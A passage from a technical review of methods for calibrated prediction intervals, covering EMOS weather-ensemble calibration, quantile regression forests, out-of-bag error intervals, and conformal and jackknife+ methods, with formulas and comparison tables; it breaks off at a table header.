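Meteorologists had dealt with the same problem earlier. A weather centre runs its model several times from slightly different starting conditions, and the spread of the runs indicates how predictable the weather is that day. The runs typically differ too little, because they share the model's errors. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2005), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, replace the raw ensemble with the Gaussian

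$$N\big(a+b_1X_1+\dots+b_mX_m,\;c+d\,S^2\big),$$

where $X_1,\dots,X_m$ are the members' forecasts and $S^2$ is their variance. The method, EMOS for short, corrects the mean as well as the spread. It also makes the variance, not the standard deviation, a linear function of the ensemble's. This fits the way errors combine, since the variances of independent errors add and their standard deviations don't.

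Gneiting and colleagues re-estimated the coefficients each day from the 40 most recent days with forecasts and observations, choosing the values with the lowest average CRPS. Windows under 30 days gave unstable coefficients, and windows over 45 days adapted too slowly to the season. Maximum likelihood worked slightly worse than CRPS. For surface temperature, intervals meant to cover two-thirds of outcomes covered 72.7% with an average width of 5.9 degrees when fitted by likelihood, and 68.6% with a width of 5.4 degrees when fitted by CRPS.

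The data included the sea-level pressure forecasts whose spread Gneiting and Raftery had multiplied by a constant factor. That approach did badly when the five runs nearly coincided. In EMOS, the constant $c$ solves this problem by keeping the variance above a minimum. EMOS lowered the CRPS by 16% and the root mean squared error by 9% compared with an ensemble whose members were corrected only for bias.

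The correlation between the ensemble variance and the squared error was 0.33 over six months, but much weaker in some 40-day windows. For a forecast issued on 25 May 2000 for Hope Airport in British Columbia, the correlation in the window was 0.11 and the fitted $d$ was zero. The five runs ranged from 1003.7 to 1016.8 millibars, which as a raw ensemble forecast is a two-thirds interval. With $d$ at zero, the EMOS interval did not depend on this spread and ran from 1007.3 to 1011.9. As in the noisy runs by Palmer and colleagues, the fit gives a constant width when the spread is only weakly related to the errors. The European weather centre, ECMWF, tested several calibration methods and got its best results with EMOS for every weather variable it tried.

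The same regression works for a forest. Gneiting and colleagues give each weather model its own coefficient because the models differ in skill, but a forest's trees are interchangeable, so the regression uses only the mean and variance of their predictions. For each training case, one computes both from the trees trained without it, then fits $c$ and $d$ to the out-of-bag (OOB) residuals. For a new case, both come from the whole forest.

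## Response quantiles and out-of-bag errors in random forests, from 2006

EMOS reduces a forest's trees to a mean and a variance, but their leaves also contain the outcomes of training cases that resemble the new input. Together, these outcomes can form a whole predictive distribution. The forest's out-of-bag (OOB) errors can form one too. The two distributions often differ, because similar houses can sell for different prices that the forest still predicts well.

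### The forest as a weighted average

A new input $x$ falls into one leaf of each tree, and the tree predicts the mean outcome of the training cases there. In a leaf with four cases, each outcome has weight 1/4 and every other outcome in the training set has weight zero. A case that the bootstrap drew twice counts twice. Averaging over $B$ trees gives

$$\hat m(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n w_i(x)\,Y_i,\qquad w_i(x)=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^B\frac{N_{bi}\,\mathbf 1\{X_i\in L_b(x)\}}{\sum_j N_{bj}\,\mathbf 1\{X_j\in L_b(x)\}},$$

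where $L_b(x)$ is the leaf of tree $b$ that contains $x$ and $N_{bi}$ is the number of copies of case $i$ in that tree's sample. The weights are never negative and sum to one. A house that shares the leaf of $x$ in half the trees, each time with four other houses and no duplicates, has weight 0.5/5 = 0.1.

The forest therefore acts as a nearest-neighbour method that learns from the data which cases are near. Its trees tend to split on inputs that help predict the price, so two houses can differ in every irrelevant input and still fall in the same leaf in most trees.

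### Quantile regression forests

Meinshausen (2006), in *Quantile Regression Forests*, applied these weights to the distribution function. The probability that $Y\le y$ is itself a mean, that of an indicator equal to 1 when $Y\le y$ and 0 otherwise. The forest can estimate it as it estimates any other mean:

$$\hat F(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^n w_i(x)\,\mathbf 1\{Y_i\le y\}.$$

The estimated $\alpha$ quantile is the smallest $y$ at which $\hat F(y\mid x)$ reaches $\alpha$. The trees and the point prediction are the same as before, and the only change is that each leaf keeps its outcomes instead of their mean.

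Suppose five earlier sales carry all the weight for a house, with prices in thousands of dollars:

| Sale price | Weight | Cumulative weight |
|---|---|---|
| 340 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 380 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 400 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 410 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| 460 | 0.15 | 1.00 |

The weighted mean is 400, which is the ordinary forest prediction. The median is also 400, and the chance of a sale below 360 is 10%. The 80% interval runs from 340 to 460. The 90% interval is no wider because the forecast gives no probability to anything outside the observed prices.

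A real forest spreads its weight over more cases, but its tail estimates still depend on few of them. The quantity $1/\sum_i w_i^2$ gives the effective number of equally weighted cases behind the forecast, which is 4.4 here. Even with 50 such cases, a forecast probability of 5% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The R package adds some further sampling noise because it stores one randomly chosen observation for each leaf of each tree instead of all of them, as Meinshausen and Heinze document in *Package {quantregForest}*.

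Meinshausen proves that the largest error in $\hat F(y\mid x)$ over all $y$ tends to zero at every $x$ as the sample grows. The proof assumes that:

- the inputs have a density bounded above and away from zero;
- every leaf holds a vanishing share of the data but a growing number of cases;
- every input has at least some fixed chance of being the split variable at each node, and every split leaves at least a fixed fraction of the node's cases on each side;
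- the distribution of the outcome changes smoothly with the input, and its distribution function is strictly increasing in $y$.

As the number of observations in each leaf grows, $\sum_i w_i^2$ goes to zero, which removes the sampling noise. The neighbours also get closer to $x$ because each leaf holds a vanishing share of the data. Software with a fixed leaf size violates the first condition. Meinshausen also notes that the theorem gives no rate of convergence and holds for a forest of any size, although a single tree does far worse in practice than a large ensemble.

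With finite data, the intervals can be too wide because they include differences in the true mean among the neighbours as noise, or too narrow because they omit the error of the forest's own average. The variance that combines the spread within and between leaves has the same two problems. Suppose the prediction is unbiased, the noise has constant variance $\sigma^2$, the true means of the neighbours also have variance $\sigma^2$, and $\sum_i w_i^2=0.1$. The forecast variance is then $1.9\sigma^2$ instead of the correct $1.1\sigma^2$, and with Gaussian distributions the nominal 95% interval covers 99% of outcomes. On Meinshausen's five datasets, 95% intervals covered between 90.2% and 98.6% of outcomes.

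### One distribution of out-of-bag errors for every input

Zhang and colleagues avoid counting predictable differences as noise by working with errors. Their interval is

$$\big[\hat m(x)+D_{\alpha/2},\;\hat m(x)+D_{1-\alpha/2}\big],$$

where $D_\gamma$ is the $\gamma$ quantile of all $n$ OOB errors $Y_i-\hat m_{\mathrm{OOB}}(X_i)$. If the errors look symmetric, they recommend $\hat m(x)\pm d$ instead, where $d$ is the $1-\alpha$ quantile of the absolute errors, and they used this version in all their experiments. This is the earlier method of adding resampled errors to a fixed prediction, with OOB errors in place of held-out ones. In the running example, with a standard error of prediction of about 37, roughly 80% of OOB errors lie within ±48, so the 80% interval for the house runs from 352 to 448.

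Zhang and colleagues prove that the coverage is right in large samples under four conditions:

1. The training cases and the new case are independent draws from one distribution.
2. The outcome is $Y=m(X)+e$, where the noise $e$ has mean zero and is independent of the input.
3. The noise has a continuous distribution.
4. The forest's predictions, including the OOB ones, converge to the true mean.

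As the model error vanishes, the OOB errors and the error on the new case become draws of $e$. All four kinds of coverage then approach the stated level, though the two that fix the input also require the forest to converge at that input. The second condition rules out noise whose variance or shape changes with the input. The shape changes, for example, when prices are skewed upwards in one district and symmetric in the next.

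Their simulation covered 90 scenarios, combining three mean functions, three kinds of noise (constant Gaussian, heavy-tailed, and Gaussian with changing variance), correlated or uncorrelated inputs, and five training sizes from 200 to 5,000. Each scenario used 200 training sets and 90% intervals from forests of 2,000 trees. The comparison methods were quantile forests and split conformal intervals, which fit the forest to one half of the data and take errors from the other half.

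The OOB and split conformal intervals had coverage very close to 90% in every scenario when averaged over training sets. Their coverage for individual training sets clustered more tightly around 90% as the data grew. Quantile forests were more likely to cover too much or too little. OOB intervals tended to be the narrowest, except where the quantile forest covered well below 90%.

The results for coverage at a fixed input were less one-sided. Quantile forests did better in most scenarios where the noise variance changed, since the width of their intervals can change with it. But they also varied more from one training set to the next, and at the centre of the input space with correlated inputs, they did worse in seven of the nine combinations of mean function and noise.

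Zhang and colleagues then tested the methods on 60 real datasets with between 96 and 45,730 cases, using five-fold cross-validation repeated 20 times. Marginal coverage again centred on 90% for the OOB and split conformal intervals, but quantile forest coverage was far from 90% on many datasets. OOB intervals were narrower than split conformal ones on almost all 60 datasets, as expected, since the split conformal forest trains on only half the cases. They were about as wide as the quantile forest intervals or narrower, except on a few datasets where the quantile forest covered too little. Real data rarely contain repeated outcomes at one input, so the comparison could not measure coverage at a given input, where quantile forests have their main advantage.

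### Tuning a forest for quantiles

Zhang and colleagues chose the leaf size and the number of inputs considered at each split to minimise squared error. That suits the OOB interval, whose width depends on the size of the errors, but quantile forests may need other settings. On a dataset of concrete strength, they found that changing these two settings moved the quantile forest's coverage above and below 90% but hardly affected the OOB interval's coverage.

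Berkowitz, Altman and Loughin (2025), in *Targeted tuning of random forests for quantile estimation and prediction intervals*, tune for coverage instead. For each combination of settings, they compute out-of-bag estimates of, say, the 10% quantile for all training cases. The loss is the absolute difference between 10% and the share of outcomes at or below their estimates. For an 80% interval, they tune the lower and upper ends separately, then choose the pair of forests with the narrowest interval among those that cover at least 80% of training outcomes.

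They tested this on 1,080 simulated datasets from 108 settings, with 300 to 2,500 training cases and 4 or 10 inputs. The tuned estimates of the 10% quantile had no detectable coverage bias in 95 of the 108 settings. With default settings the number was 37, and with tuning for squared error only 30, so the usual tuning was worse than none. The results for 80% intervals were:

| Method | Mean coverage | SD of coverage | Range of coverage | Mean width |
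|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile forest, default | 80.3% | 3.5 points | 69.8–90.4% | 3.65 |
| Quantile forest, tuned | 79.8% | 2.0 points | 70.8–88.6% | 3.58 |
| OOB errors | 80.0% | 1.7 points | 72.9–87.2% | 3.51 |
| Split conformal | 79.9% | 2.3 points | 68.4–88.9% | 3.56 |

The default quantile forest's coverage was too high in some settings and too low in others, so its average coverage looked similar to that of the other methods. Tuning removed most of the disadvantage that Zhang and colleagues found. The OOB interval was still slightly narrower and more consistent, and it required fitting only one forest rather than many across a tuning grid.

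The simulated noise was Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.2 everywhere, which is the ideal case for the OOB interval. Berkowitz and colleagues point this out and expect tuned quantile forests to do better when the noise changes with the input, but did not test this. If the true mean were known, an 80% interval would be 3.08 wide, so model error makes the best interval in the table about 14% wider.

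Tuning does not always remove the bias in the quantiles. With ten continuous inputs that all matter and a strong signal, the quantiles were biased even when the settings were chosen with knowledge of the test results. Raising the training size from 2,500 to 50,000 reduced the bias in coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points. A tree needs a great many leaves to follow a surface that slopes in ten directions, and with too few, each leaf mixes cases with quite different true means.

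### Coverage from stability

Convergence to the true mean is a demanding condition, and a user can't verify it. Wang, Wu and Nettleton (2023), in *Stability of Random Forests and Coverage of Random-Forest Prediction Intervals*, replace it with stability, which requires only that leaving out one training case seldom changes a prediction by much. For a forest of infinitely many trees they prove

$$P\big(|\hat m(X)-\hat m_{-i}(X)|>\varepsilon\big)\le\nu,\qquad \nu\approx\frac{1.72\,E[\max_i Y_i^2]}{n\,\varepsilon^2},$$

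where $\hat m_{-i}$ is the forest without case $i$. The factor 1.72 is the ratio 0.632/0.368, the odds that a bootstrap sample contains a given case. The largest outcome enters because a forest's prediction can't leave the range of its training outcomes, and this limits how far a single case can move it.

Stability matters because the OOB errors come from forests that each lack one case, while the new prediction comes from the full forest. If the two kinds of forest nearly agree, their errors are interchangeable up to $\varepsilon$. With infinitely many trees, widening the OOB interval by $\varepsilon$ on each side guarantees marginal coverage of at least $1-\alpha-2\sqrt\nu$. Narrowing it by $\varepsilon$ keeps coverage below $1-\alpha+\frac1{n+1}+2\sqrt\nu$ if no two errors are equal. A finite forest adds further terms to these bounds, which vanish if the squared outcome has light tails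 and the number of trees grows at least as fast as $(\log n)^2$.

The guarantee is weak at ordinary sample sizes. Suppose the outcomes are symmetric around zero and their squares follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so their standard deviation is 1. With 1,000 cases, the expected largest square is about 7.5. To guarantee even 85% coverage from a nominal 90% interval, $\nu$ must be 0.000625, and the interval must extend 4.5 standard deviations further on each side. With a million cases, an extra 0.2 standard deviations on each side is enough.

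Wang and colleagues also show that the interval without any widening reaches its nominal marginal coverage in the limit, under the additional condition that the distribution functions of the absolute errors don't become arbitrarily steep as the sample grows. The theorem doesn't require the forest to converge, and it allows the noise to depend on the input. However, it covers only marginal coverage, so the intervals could still cover nearly all flats and too few villas.

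The bounds are probably pessimistic. Wang and colleagues drew 3,000 training outcomes from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean, and grew 1,000 trees. For each training case, they compared the full forest's predictions for 1,000 test cases with those of the trees grown without that case. At least 95% of the predictions differed by less than 0.24, and the distribution of out-of-bag errors closely resembled that of the test errors.

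### Weighting the errors by shared leaves

Lu and Hardin combine the two approaches, using errors as Zhang and colleagues do but giving more weight to those of similar cases. For a new input $x$, they count the trees in which training case $i$ is out of bag and shares the leaf of $x$. Dividing by the total of these counts over all cases gives a weight $v_i(x)$, and the estimated distribution of the prediction error is

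$$\hat F_E(e\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^n v_i(x)\,\mathbf 1\{Y_i-\hat m_{\mathrm{OOB}}(X_i)\le e\}.$$

Adding the quantiles of the out-of-bag error distribution to $\hat m(x)$ gives the interval. The method measures a training case's similarity to $x$ using only the trees that did not train on that case, because no tree trained on the new case either.

If the OOB predictions for the five sales were 365, 385, 395, 415 and 435, the errors would be −25, −5, 5, −5 and 25. With the same weights as before, the 80% interval would run from 375 to 425, compared with 340 to 460 for the quantile forest. It is narrower because the prices varied mostly due to differences between the houses, and the forest had predicted much of that variation. The interval is also narrower than the ±48 from all OOB errors, because the forest predicts this kind of house better than most.

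Lu and Hardin compared 95% intervals on six simulated and three real datasets, with 1,000 repetitions each. The table gives coverage, with the average width in brackets.

| Data | Quantile forest | All OOB errors | Weighted OOB errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear mean, constant noise | 94.9% (8.04) | 94.9% (7.92) | 94.8% (7.95) |
| Five clusters | 93.0% (15.15) | 94.9% (15.83) | 94.5% (13.94) |
| Step in the mean | 94.4% (9.15) | 94.9% (8.28) | 94.5% (8.17) |
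| Friedman's function | 99.2% (36.27) | 94.9% (23.34) | 96.9% (22.01) |
| Constant mean, changing noise | 96.0% (0.82) | 94.9% (0.84) | 96.7% (0.83) |
| Mean and noise from different inputs | 95.7% (18.07) | 94.8% (17.22) | 95.1% (17.25) |
| Boston house prices | 98.1% (15.57) | 94.6% (12.64) | 94.7% (11.16) |
| Abalone age | 96.9% (7.95) | 95.0% (9.11) | 94.9% (8.17) |
| Servo motor response | 95.1% (24.42) | 94.3% (21.13) | 94.6% (18.85) |

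Weighting the errors helps most where the noise differs between recognisable groups, such as the clusters, whose noise standard deviations range from 1 to 5. It didn't help in the simulation with a linear mean and constant noise, where errors from all inputs are about equally relevant. The quantile forest did worst on Friedman's function, a standard test with a strong curved signal. The noise there justifies intervals only 3.9 wide, and the rest of the quantile forest's interval width reflects variation in the true mean that the forest hasn't resolved. Although that noise is constant, weighting the errors still narrowed the intervals and raised coverage, probably because the size of the forest's own error varies with the input. On the abalone data, however, the quantile forest's intervals were narrower than those of both other methods and still had higher coverage.

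None of the methods worked well in the simulation where one input controlled the mean and another controlled the noise. Ordinary trees split where the mean changes, so cases in the same leaf have similar means but different noise levels. The noise standard deviation ranged from 2 to 6. Even with perfect predictions of the mean, an interval of constant width 17.2 would cover only 85% of outcomes where the noise was greatest and almost all where it was smallest.

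The mean of the weighted errors estimates the forest's bias at $x$, so adding it to the prediction corrects for that bias. With 200 training cases, this correction lowered the mean squared error from 2.01 to 1.46 for a step function and from 7.02 to 4.93 for Friedman's function, but raised it from 1.06 to 1.09 on pure noise. Lu and Hardin prove consistency only for a stricter version that divides the data into three parts and grows separate forests for the errors and the weights. They recommend the simpler version in practice because it uses the data more efficiently and did as well in simulations.

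### An independent comparison

Alakuş, Larocque and Labbe (2021), in *RFpredInterval*, compared these methods in 28 simulated scenarios and on 13 real prediction problems. At a nominal 95%, quantile forests averaged 97.5% coverage in the simulations. They were run with default settings, so tuning may reduce some of the excess coverage. Intervals from weighted out-of-bag errors averaged 95.7%, but their coverage varied more between scenarios than that of intervals from unweighted errors.

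The comparison includes a method of their own. A second forest predicts the first forest's OOB errors from the same inputs, and its prediction is added to the first forest's as a bias correction. The interval then comes from the corrected errors of cases that share leaves with $x$ in the second forest, and cross-validation adjusts its nominal level. Four of the real problems show the range of results:

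| Data | Quantile forest | All OOB errors | Weighted OOB errors | Two forests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames house prices (thousand dollars) | 98.7% (118) | 95.0% (90.3) | 96.1% (81.6) | 95.5% (69.3) |
| Abalone age | 97.1% (8.03) | 95.0% (8.90) | 94.6% (8.05) | 94.7% (8.18) |
| Car fuel economy | 96.7% (12.0) | 94.7% (11.1) | 92.9% (9.76) | 94.5% (10.0) |
| Heating load of buildings | 98.8% (7.79) | 95.0% (4.16) | 98.7% (3.43) | 95.1% (1.48) |

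Weighted errors gave narrower intervals than unweighted errors on all 13 problems, but their coverage ranged from 92.9% to 98.7%, while coverage with unweighted errors ranged from 94.6% to 95.0%. Users who need reliable marginal coverage have reason to prefer the unweighted version or to recalibrate the weighted one. The two-forest method gave clearly the narrowest intervals on nine of the 13 problems. Much of its advantage comes from better point predictions, and because it changes the point predictor, it is not purely a wrapper.

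In one simulated problem, five inputs determined the mean and five others determined the noise. With 1,000 training cases, all four methods had nearly the same coverage, with interval widths between 5.5 and 5.7. This fits Lu and Hardin's finding that leaves built to predict the mean can't separate cases by how noisy they are.

### Errors of the nearest neighbours

Rhodes, Brown and Wilkinson (2025), in *Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities*, select errors more simply. They rank training cases by the forest weights $w_i(x)$, which they interpret as proximities, and take the plain quantiles of the OOB errors of the $k$ nearest. By default, $k$ includes every case with a positive weight. Setting $k=n$ gives the interval of Zhang and colleagues, so $k$ controls how local the interval is. On 35 public datasets, coverage generally reached its target with about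 200 neighbours, around 3% of the average dataset, and the intervals were typically narrower than those that used all the errors.

Rhodes and colleagues summarise the comparison with a score of their own,

$$\frac{1}{\text{width}\times(1+|\text{coverage}-\text{target}|)},$$

where higher is better. Averaged over the datasets and five target levels from 70% to 99%, it was 1.97 for their method, 1.85 for unweighted OOB errors and 1.76 for quantile forests.

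This score favours intervals that are too narrow. With Gaussian errors, halving the width of a correct 90% interval lowers its coverage to 59% but raises the score by about half, and the score grows without limit as the interval shrinks towards a point. The ranking therefore can't show that the local intervals are better, and Rhodes and colleagues don't tabulate coverage separately or include Lu and Hardin's method. Computing the interval score, which penalises each miss in proportion to its size, on the same 35 datasets would settle whether the local intervals are better.

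## Conformal prediction and the jackknife+, mainly from 2018

The coverage proofs for out-of-bag (OOB) intervals need either a forest that converges to the true mean or a very large sample. Conformal prediction, which builds prediction intervals around any point predictor, needs neither. The intervals' marginal coverage reaches the stated level at every sample size if the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the cases, including the new case, is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but a series that drifts over time is not.

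### From support vectors to regression

The idea began in classification. In *Learning by Transduction*, a 1998 conference paper that went online fifteen years later, Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (2013) wanted a measure of confidence for each prediction of a support vector machine. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that depends on only some of the training cases, called the support vectors.

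Their method adds the new case to the training set twice, once with each label, and refits the machine each time. Suppose the machine classifies a handwritten digit as a 7, and labelling it a 2 would make it one of 40 support vectors among 801 cases. If 2 were the true label, the new digit would be as likely as any other case to be a support vector, with a chance of 40/801, or about 5%. The confidence in the 7 is therefore about 95%.

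Gammerman and colleagues tried this on postal images of 2s and 7s, with 800 training and 100 test cases. Choosing the label with the higher confidence led to five errors and one undecided case, while the ordinary machine made one error. They therefore kept the machine's predictions and attached the confidence to them, so the method became a wrapper around the machine.

In regression the unknown is a number, so one has to try many values instead of two labels. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (Lei, G'Sell and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2018) describes this full conformal method for any learning algorithm that ignores the order of its training cases. For each trial price $y$ for the new house, the method adds the pair $(x,y)$ to the $n$ training cases, refits the model and ranks all $n+1$ absolute residuals. The interval includes $y$ if the new house's residual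 is among the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$ smallest. Using training residuals does no harm here, because the model is as likely to overfit the new case as the old ones.

Vovk had already proved that the coverage is at least $1-\alpha$. Lei and colleagues added that it is at most $1-\alpha+\frac1{n+1}$ when the residuals have a continuous distribution. If a model fits every training outcome exactly, all its residuals are zero and therefore tied. Lei and colleagues count tied residuals as smaller than the new one, so their rule would reject every trial value and leave the prediction set empty. Counting only strictly smaller residuals restores the guarantee but makes the interval for such a model infinite.

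The main obstacle is computing time. With 200 trial prices for each of 1,000 new houses, the method needs 200,000 fits.

### Split conformal prediction

Splitting the data reduces the work to a single fit. Papadopoulos and colleagues proposed this in 2002, and Lei and colleagues promoted it as a powerful method that others seemed to have overlooked. The steps are:

1. Divide the cases at random into a training part and a calibration part with $m$ cases.
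2. Fit the model to the training part.
3. Compute the absolute residuals $R_1,\dots,R_m$ of the calibration cases.
4. Let $k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(m+1)\rceil$ and let $d$ be the $k$th smallest of these residuals. If $k>m$, set $d=\infty$.
5. For every new input $x$, issue the interval $\hat m(x)\pm d$.

With 99 calibration cases and a 95% target, $k=0.95\times100=95$, so the half-width is the 95th smallest absolute residual.

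The proof takes a few lines. Hold the fitted model fixed. The calibration cases and the new case played no part in the fit, so their $m+1$ absolute residuals are exchangeable. If no two are equal, the new residual is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $m+1$. The outcome lies in the interval exactly when this rank is at most $k$, which has probability

$$\frac{k}{m+1}\;\ge\;1-\alpha .$$

Rounding $k$ up adds less than $1/(m+1)$ to the coverage, and ties can only increase the coverage. The argument doesn't depend on the model's accuracy or the distribution of the noise. The earlier method of reading percentiles off a list of 100 held-out errors covered 89.1% instead of 90%, and using $m+1$ in place of $m$ removes this shortfall.

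The probability in the proof averages over calibration sets, but a user has only one. For independent cases with continuous residuals, the coverage of the resulting interval follows a beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $m+1-k$. For a 95% target this gives:

| Calibration cases | Rank used | Mean coverage | SD of coverage | Chance that coverage is below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | none (infinite interval) | 100% | 0 | 0 |
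| 19 | 19 | 95.0% | 4.8 points | 13.5% |
| 50 | 49 | 96.1% | 2.7 points | 3.4% |
| 99 | 95 | 95.0% | 2.2 points | 2.5% |
| 999 | 950 | 95.0% | 0.7 points | almost 0 |

With fewer than 19 calibration cases, no finite interval can guarantee 95% coverage. With 18, for example, a new residual exceeds the largest calibration residual with probability 1/19, which is more than 5%. A user making thousands of predictions from one calibration set should want closer to 1,000 calibration cases than 19.

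### The jackknife+

The model is not trained on the calibration cases, which tends to make the intervals wider, as in the comparison of forests by Zhang and colleagues.

The jackknife uses every case both to fit the model and to compute residuals. It fits the model $n$ more times, leaving out a different case each time, and computes the leave-one-out residuals $R_i=|Y_i-\hat m_{-i}(X_i)|$. The interval is $\hat m(x)$ plus or minus a quantile of these residuals. This usually works, but it has no distribution-free guarantee, because the full model is trained on one more case than the models that produced the residuals. For example, an algorithm might predict well when trained on 99 cases but add a million to every prediction when trained on 100. With 100 cases, all the leave-one-out residuals would be small, and the interval around the full model's prediction would miss the outcome every time.

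Barber and colleagues published the jackknife+ in 2019 to close this gap. Kim, Xu and Barber (2020), in *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap*, define it as follows. For each training case, take the prediction at $x$ from the model that left that case out, and compute

$$\hat m_{-i}(x)-R_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat m_{-i}(x)+R_i .$$

The interval runs from the $\lfloor\alpha(n+1)\rfloor$th smallest of the lower values to the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$th smallest of the upper values. With 99 cases and a 95% target, these are the 5th smallest lower value and the 95th smallest upper value. The interval doesn't use the full model, so the faulty algorithm above would not harm it.

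The guaranteed coverage is only $1-2\alpha$, or 90% for a nominal 95% interval. To see where the 2 comes from, add the new case to the training set and let $R_{ij}$ be the absolute error on case $i$ of a model trained without cases $i$ and $j$. Each pair of cases now has a contest, which case $i$ wins if $R_{ij}>R_{ji}$. If the new outcome falls outside the interval, the new case must have won at least $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ of its $n$ contests. Call any case with that many wins strange, and suppose there are $s$ of them. Each strange case has at most $\alpha(n+1)-1$ contests that it did not win. The strange cases also have $s(s-1)/2$ contests among themselves, each with at most one winner, so

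$$\frac{s(s-1)}2\;\le\;s\,\{\alpha(n+1)-1\},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad s<2\alpha(n+1).$$

By exchangeability, the new case is no more likely than any other to be strange, so the chance of a miss is below $2\alpha$.

In split conformal prediction, each case has a single residual, so the contests follow one ranking and at most $\alpha(n+1)$ cases can win that often. In the jackknife+, a case's residual changes with its opponent, so the contests can form cycles, as in rock, paper, scissors. Worst-case coverage requires many such cycles. If leaving out one more case hardly changes the predictions, $R_{ij}$ hardly depends on $j$, so the contests nearly follow a ranking and coverage is close to $1-\alpha$.

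### Reusing an ensemble's left-out members

For a forest, the jackknife+ would need a new forest for every training case. With 1,000 cases and 500 trees per forest, that is 500,000 trees. Kim and colleagues avoid this with the jackknife+-after-bootstrap, which needs only the original 500 trees because it takes $\hat m_{-i}$ to be the average of the trees whose bootstrap sample left out case $i$. It uses the same OOB residuals as the interval of Zhang and colleagues. The only difference is that it puts each residual around the prediction of the trees that produced it, whereas their interval puts every residual around the full forest's prediction.

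The $1-2\alpha$ guarantee carries over under the unusual condition that the number of trees is random. In an ordinary forest, all the trees lack the new case, but only about 37% lack any particular training case, so the new case is treated differently from the others. Drawing 1,000 bootstrap samples from all $n+1$ cases and discarding those that contain the new one would treat every case alike. It would leave a binomial number of samples, about 368 give or take 15. Drawing the number of trees from that binomial distribution has the same effect. Kim and colleagues expect that using a fixed number makes no meaningful difference when the ensemble is large, and they prove coverage for a fixed number under a stability condition.

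They tested the method on data about crime rates, blog comments and the use of medical services, with ensembles of ridge regressions, small forests or neural networks. Coverage was near the 90% target throughout. The intervals were not consistently wider or narrower than those from the full jackknife+, which fits a separate ensemble for each case. The full jackknife+ took so much computation that they used only 40 training cases and ten random splits per dataset. The experiment is good evidence that the shortcut does little harm in small samples, where one would expect leaving cases out to cause the most trouble.

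### Coverage at every input is out of reach

Split conformal prediction gives 95% coverage even to a model that ignores the inputs and predicts zero for every house, though the intervals are very wide. Better predictions narrow the intervals but don't change the guarantee, which is only for marginal coverage. In the town of flats and villas, intervals of constant width would still leave the villas with too little coverage.

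Ideally, a method would guarantee coverage at every input without needing more assumptions. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) defines this as coverage of at least $1-\alpha$, for every possible distribution, at all inputs except a set of probability zero. Lei and colleagues note that finite-length intervals can't achieve this without further assumptions about the data and the model.

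The reason is that a sample contains almost no information about any exact combination of continuous inputs. Suppose the training set has 1,000 houses, and take a range of floor areas and locations so narrow that only one house in ten million falls into it. In 99.99% of samples, no training house does. Now imagine a second town that is identical except that houses in this range sell for a billion dollars. The two towns produce the same data 99.99% of the time, and a method must then give the same intervals for both. To reach 90% coverage for these houses in the second town, the interval must include a billion dollars in at least 90% of that town's samples, and therefore in at least 89.99% of the first town's. The same holds for every other price, so the interval's expected width is infinite.

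The argument fails for an input value that has positive probability, such as a district with many sales. One can then run split conformal prediction separately in each district, and the rank argument guarantees coverage within each. In the example, calibrating flats and villas separately would give 90% coverage for both, with half-widths of about 33 for flats and 99 for villas. *Beyond Point Prediction* (Mairhöfer, Szymczak and colleagues, 2026) calibrates separately in each leaf of a single tree that summarises a random forest. Every leaf then needs enough calibration cases. In the paper's medical example, a leaf had to contain at least 150 training cases, and the calibration set was half the size of the training set, so even a small leaf would have about 75 calibration cases.

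### Scaled residuals and quantiles

Other fixes change the score that the method ranks. The rank argument works for any score that treats the calibration cases and the new case alike, so one can choose a score that lets the interval width vary with the input and still keep the marginal guarantee.

One such score is $|y-\hat m(x)|/\hat\sigma(x)$, where $\hat\sigma(x)$ estimates the typical size of the error at $x$, for instance from a second model. The interval is $\hat m(x)\pm q\,\hat\sigma(x)$, with $q$ the $k$th smallest score. If $\hat\sigma$ is wrong only by a constant factor, $q$ corrects for it exactly. If the factor varies with $x$, marginal coverage is still right, but coverage is too low for some groups.

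Conformalised quantile regression, which Romano, Patterson and Candès proposed in 2019, starts from a model that estimates a lower and an upper quantile. The score is

$$\max\{\hat q_{\text{lo}}(x)-y,\;y-\hat q_{\text{hi}}(x)\},$$

which is the distance by which the outcome misses the estimated interval. It is negative if the outcome lies inside. The method moves both ends outwards by the $k$th smallest score. If a quantile forest gives 340 to 460 for a house and this score is 12, the interval becomes 328 to 472. If the score is −8, the original intervals were too wide and this one shrinks to 348 to 452.

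Conformalising adjusts every interval by the same amount, which isn't always the right correction. Suppose the estimated quantiles for flats and villas are both 20% too close to the prediction, with half-widths of 26 and 79 instead of 33 and 99. Conformalising adds about 10.6 to each half-width. Overall coverage is then 90%, but it is 93.5% for flats and 86.5% for villas. Multiplying both half-widths by 1.25 would have corrected both groups exactly. Coverage is still much closer between the two groups than it would be with a single constant width.

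Gupta, Kuchibhotla and Ramdas (2021), in *Nested conformal prediction and quantile out-of-bag ensemble methods*, combine this score with the reuse of trees that left a case out. For each training case, their method (QOOB) forms a quantile forest from the trees that did not train on the case and computes the case's score. For a new house, each of these $n$ forests gives an interval, which is widened by the score of the forest's left-out case. QOOB keeps every price that lies in more than $\alpha(n+1)-1$ of the $n$ intervals. With 99 cases and a 90% target, a price must lie in at least ten intervals. The guarantee is again $1-2\alpha$, with the same condition on the number of trees.

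The set of prices can have gaps, so it isn't always an interval. The jackknife+ interval built from the same pieces always contains the set. On the blog data, with settings that made the difference large, the average widths were 14.67 for the set, 14.73 for the smallest interval around it and 15.36 for the jackknife+ interval.

Gupta and colleagues compared five ways of using forests of 100 trees, and an eight-fold variant, on six public datasets. From each dataset, they drew 100 samples of 768 training and 232 test cases. The table gives the average widths of the 90% intervals.

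| Method | Coverage | Blog | Protein | Concrete | News | Kernel | Superconductivity |
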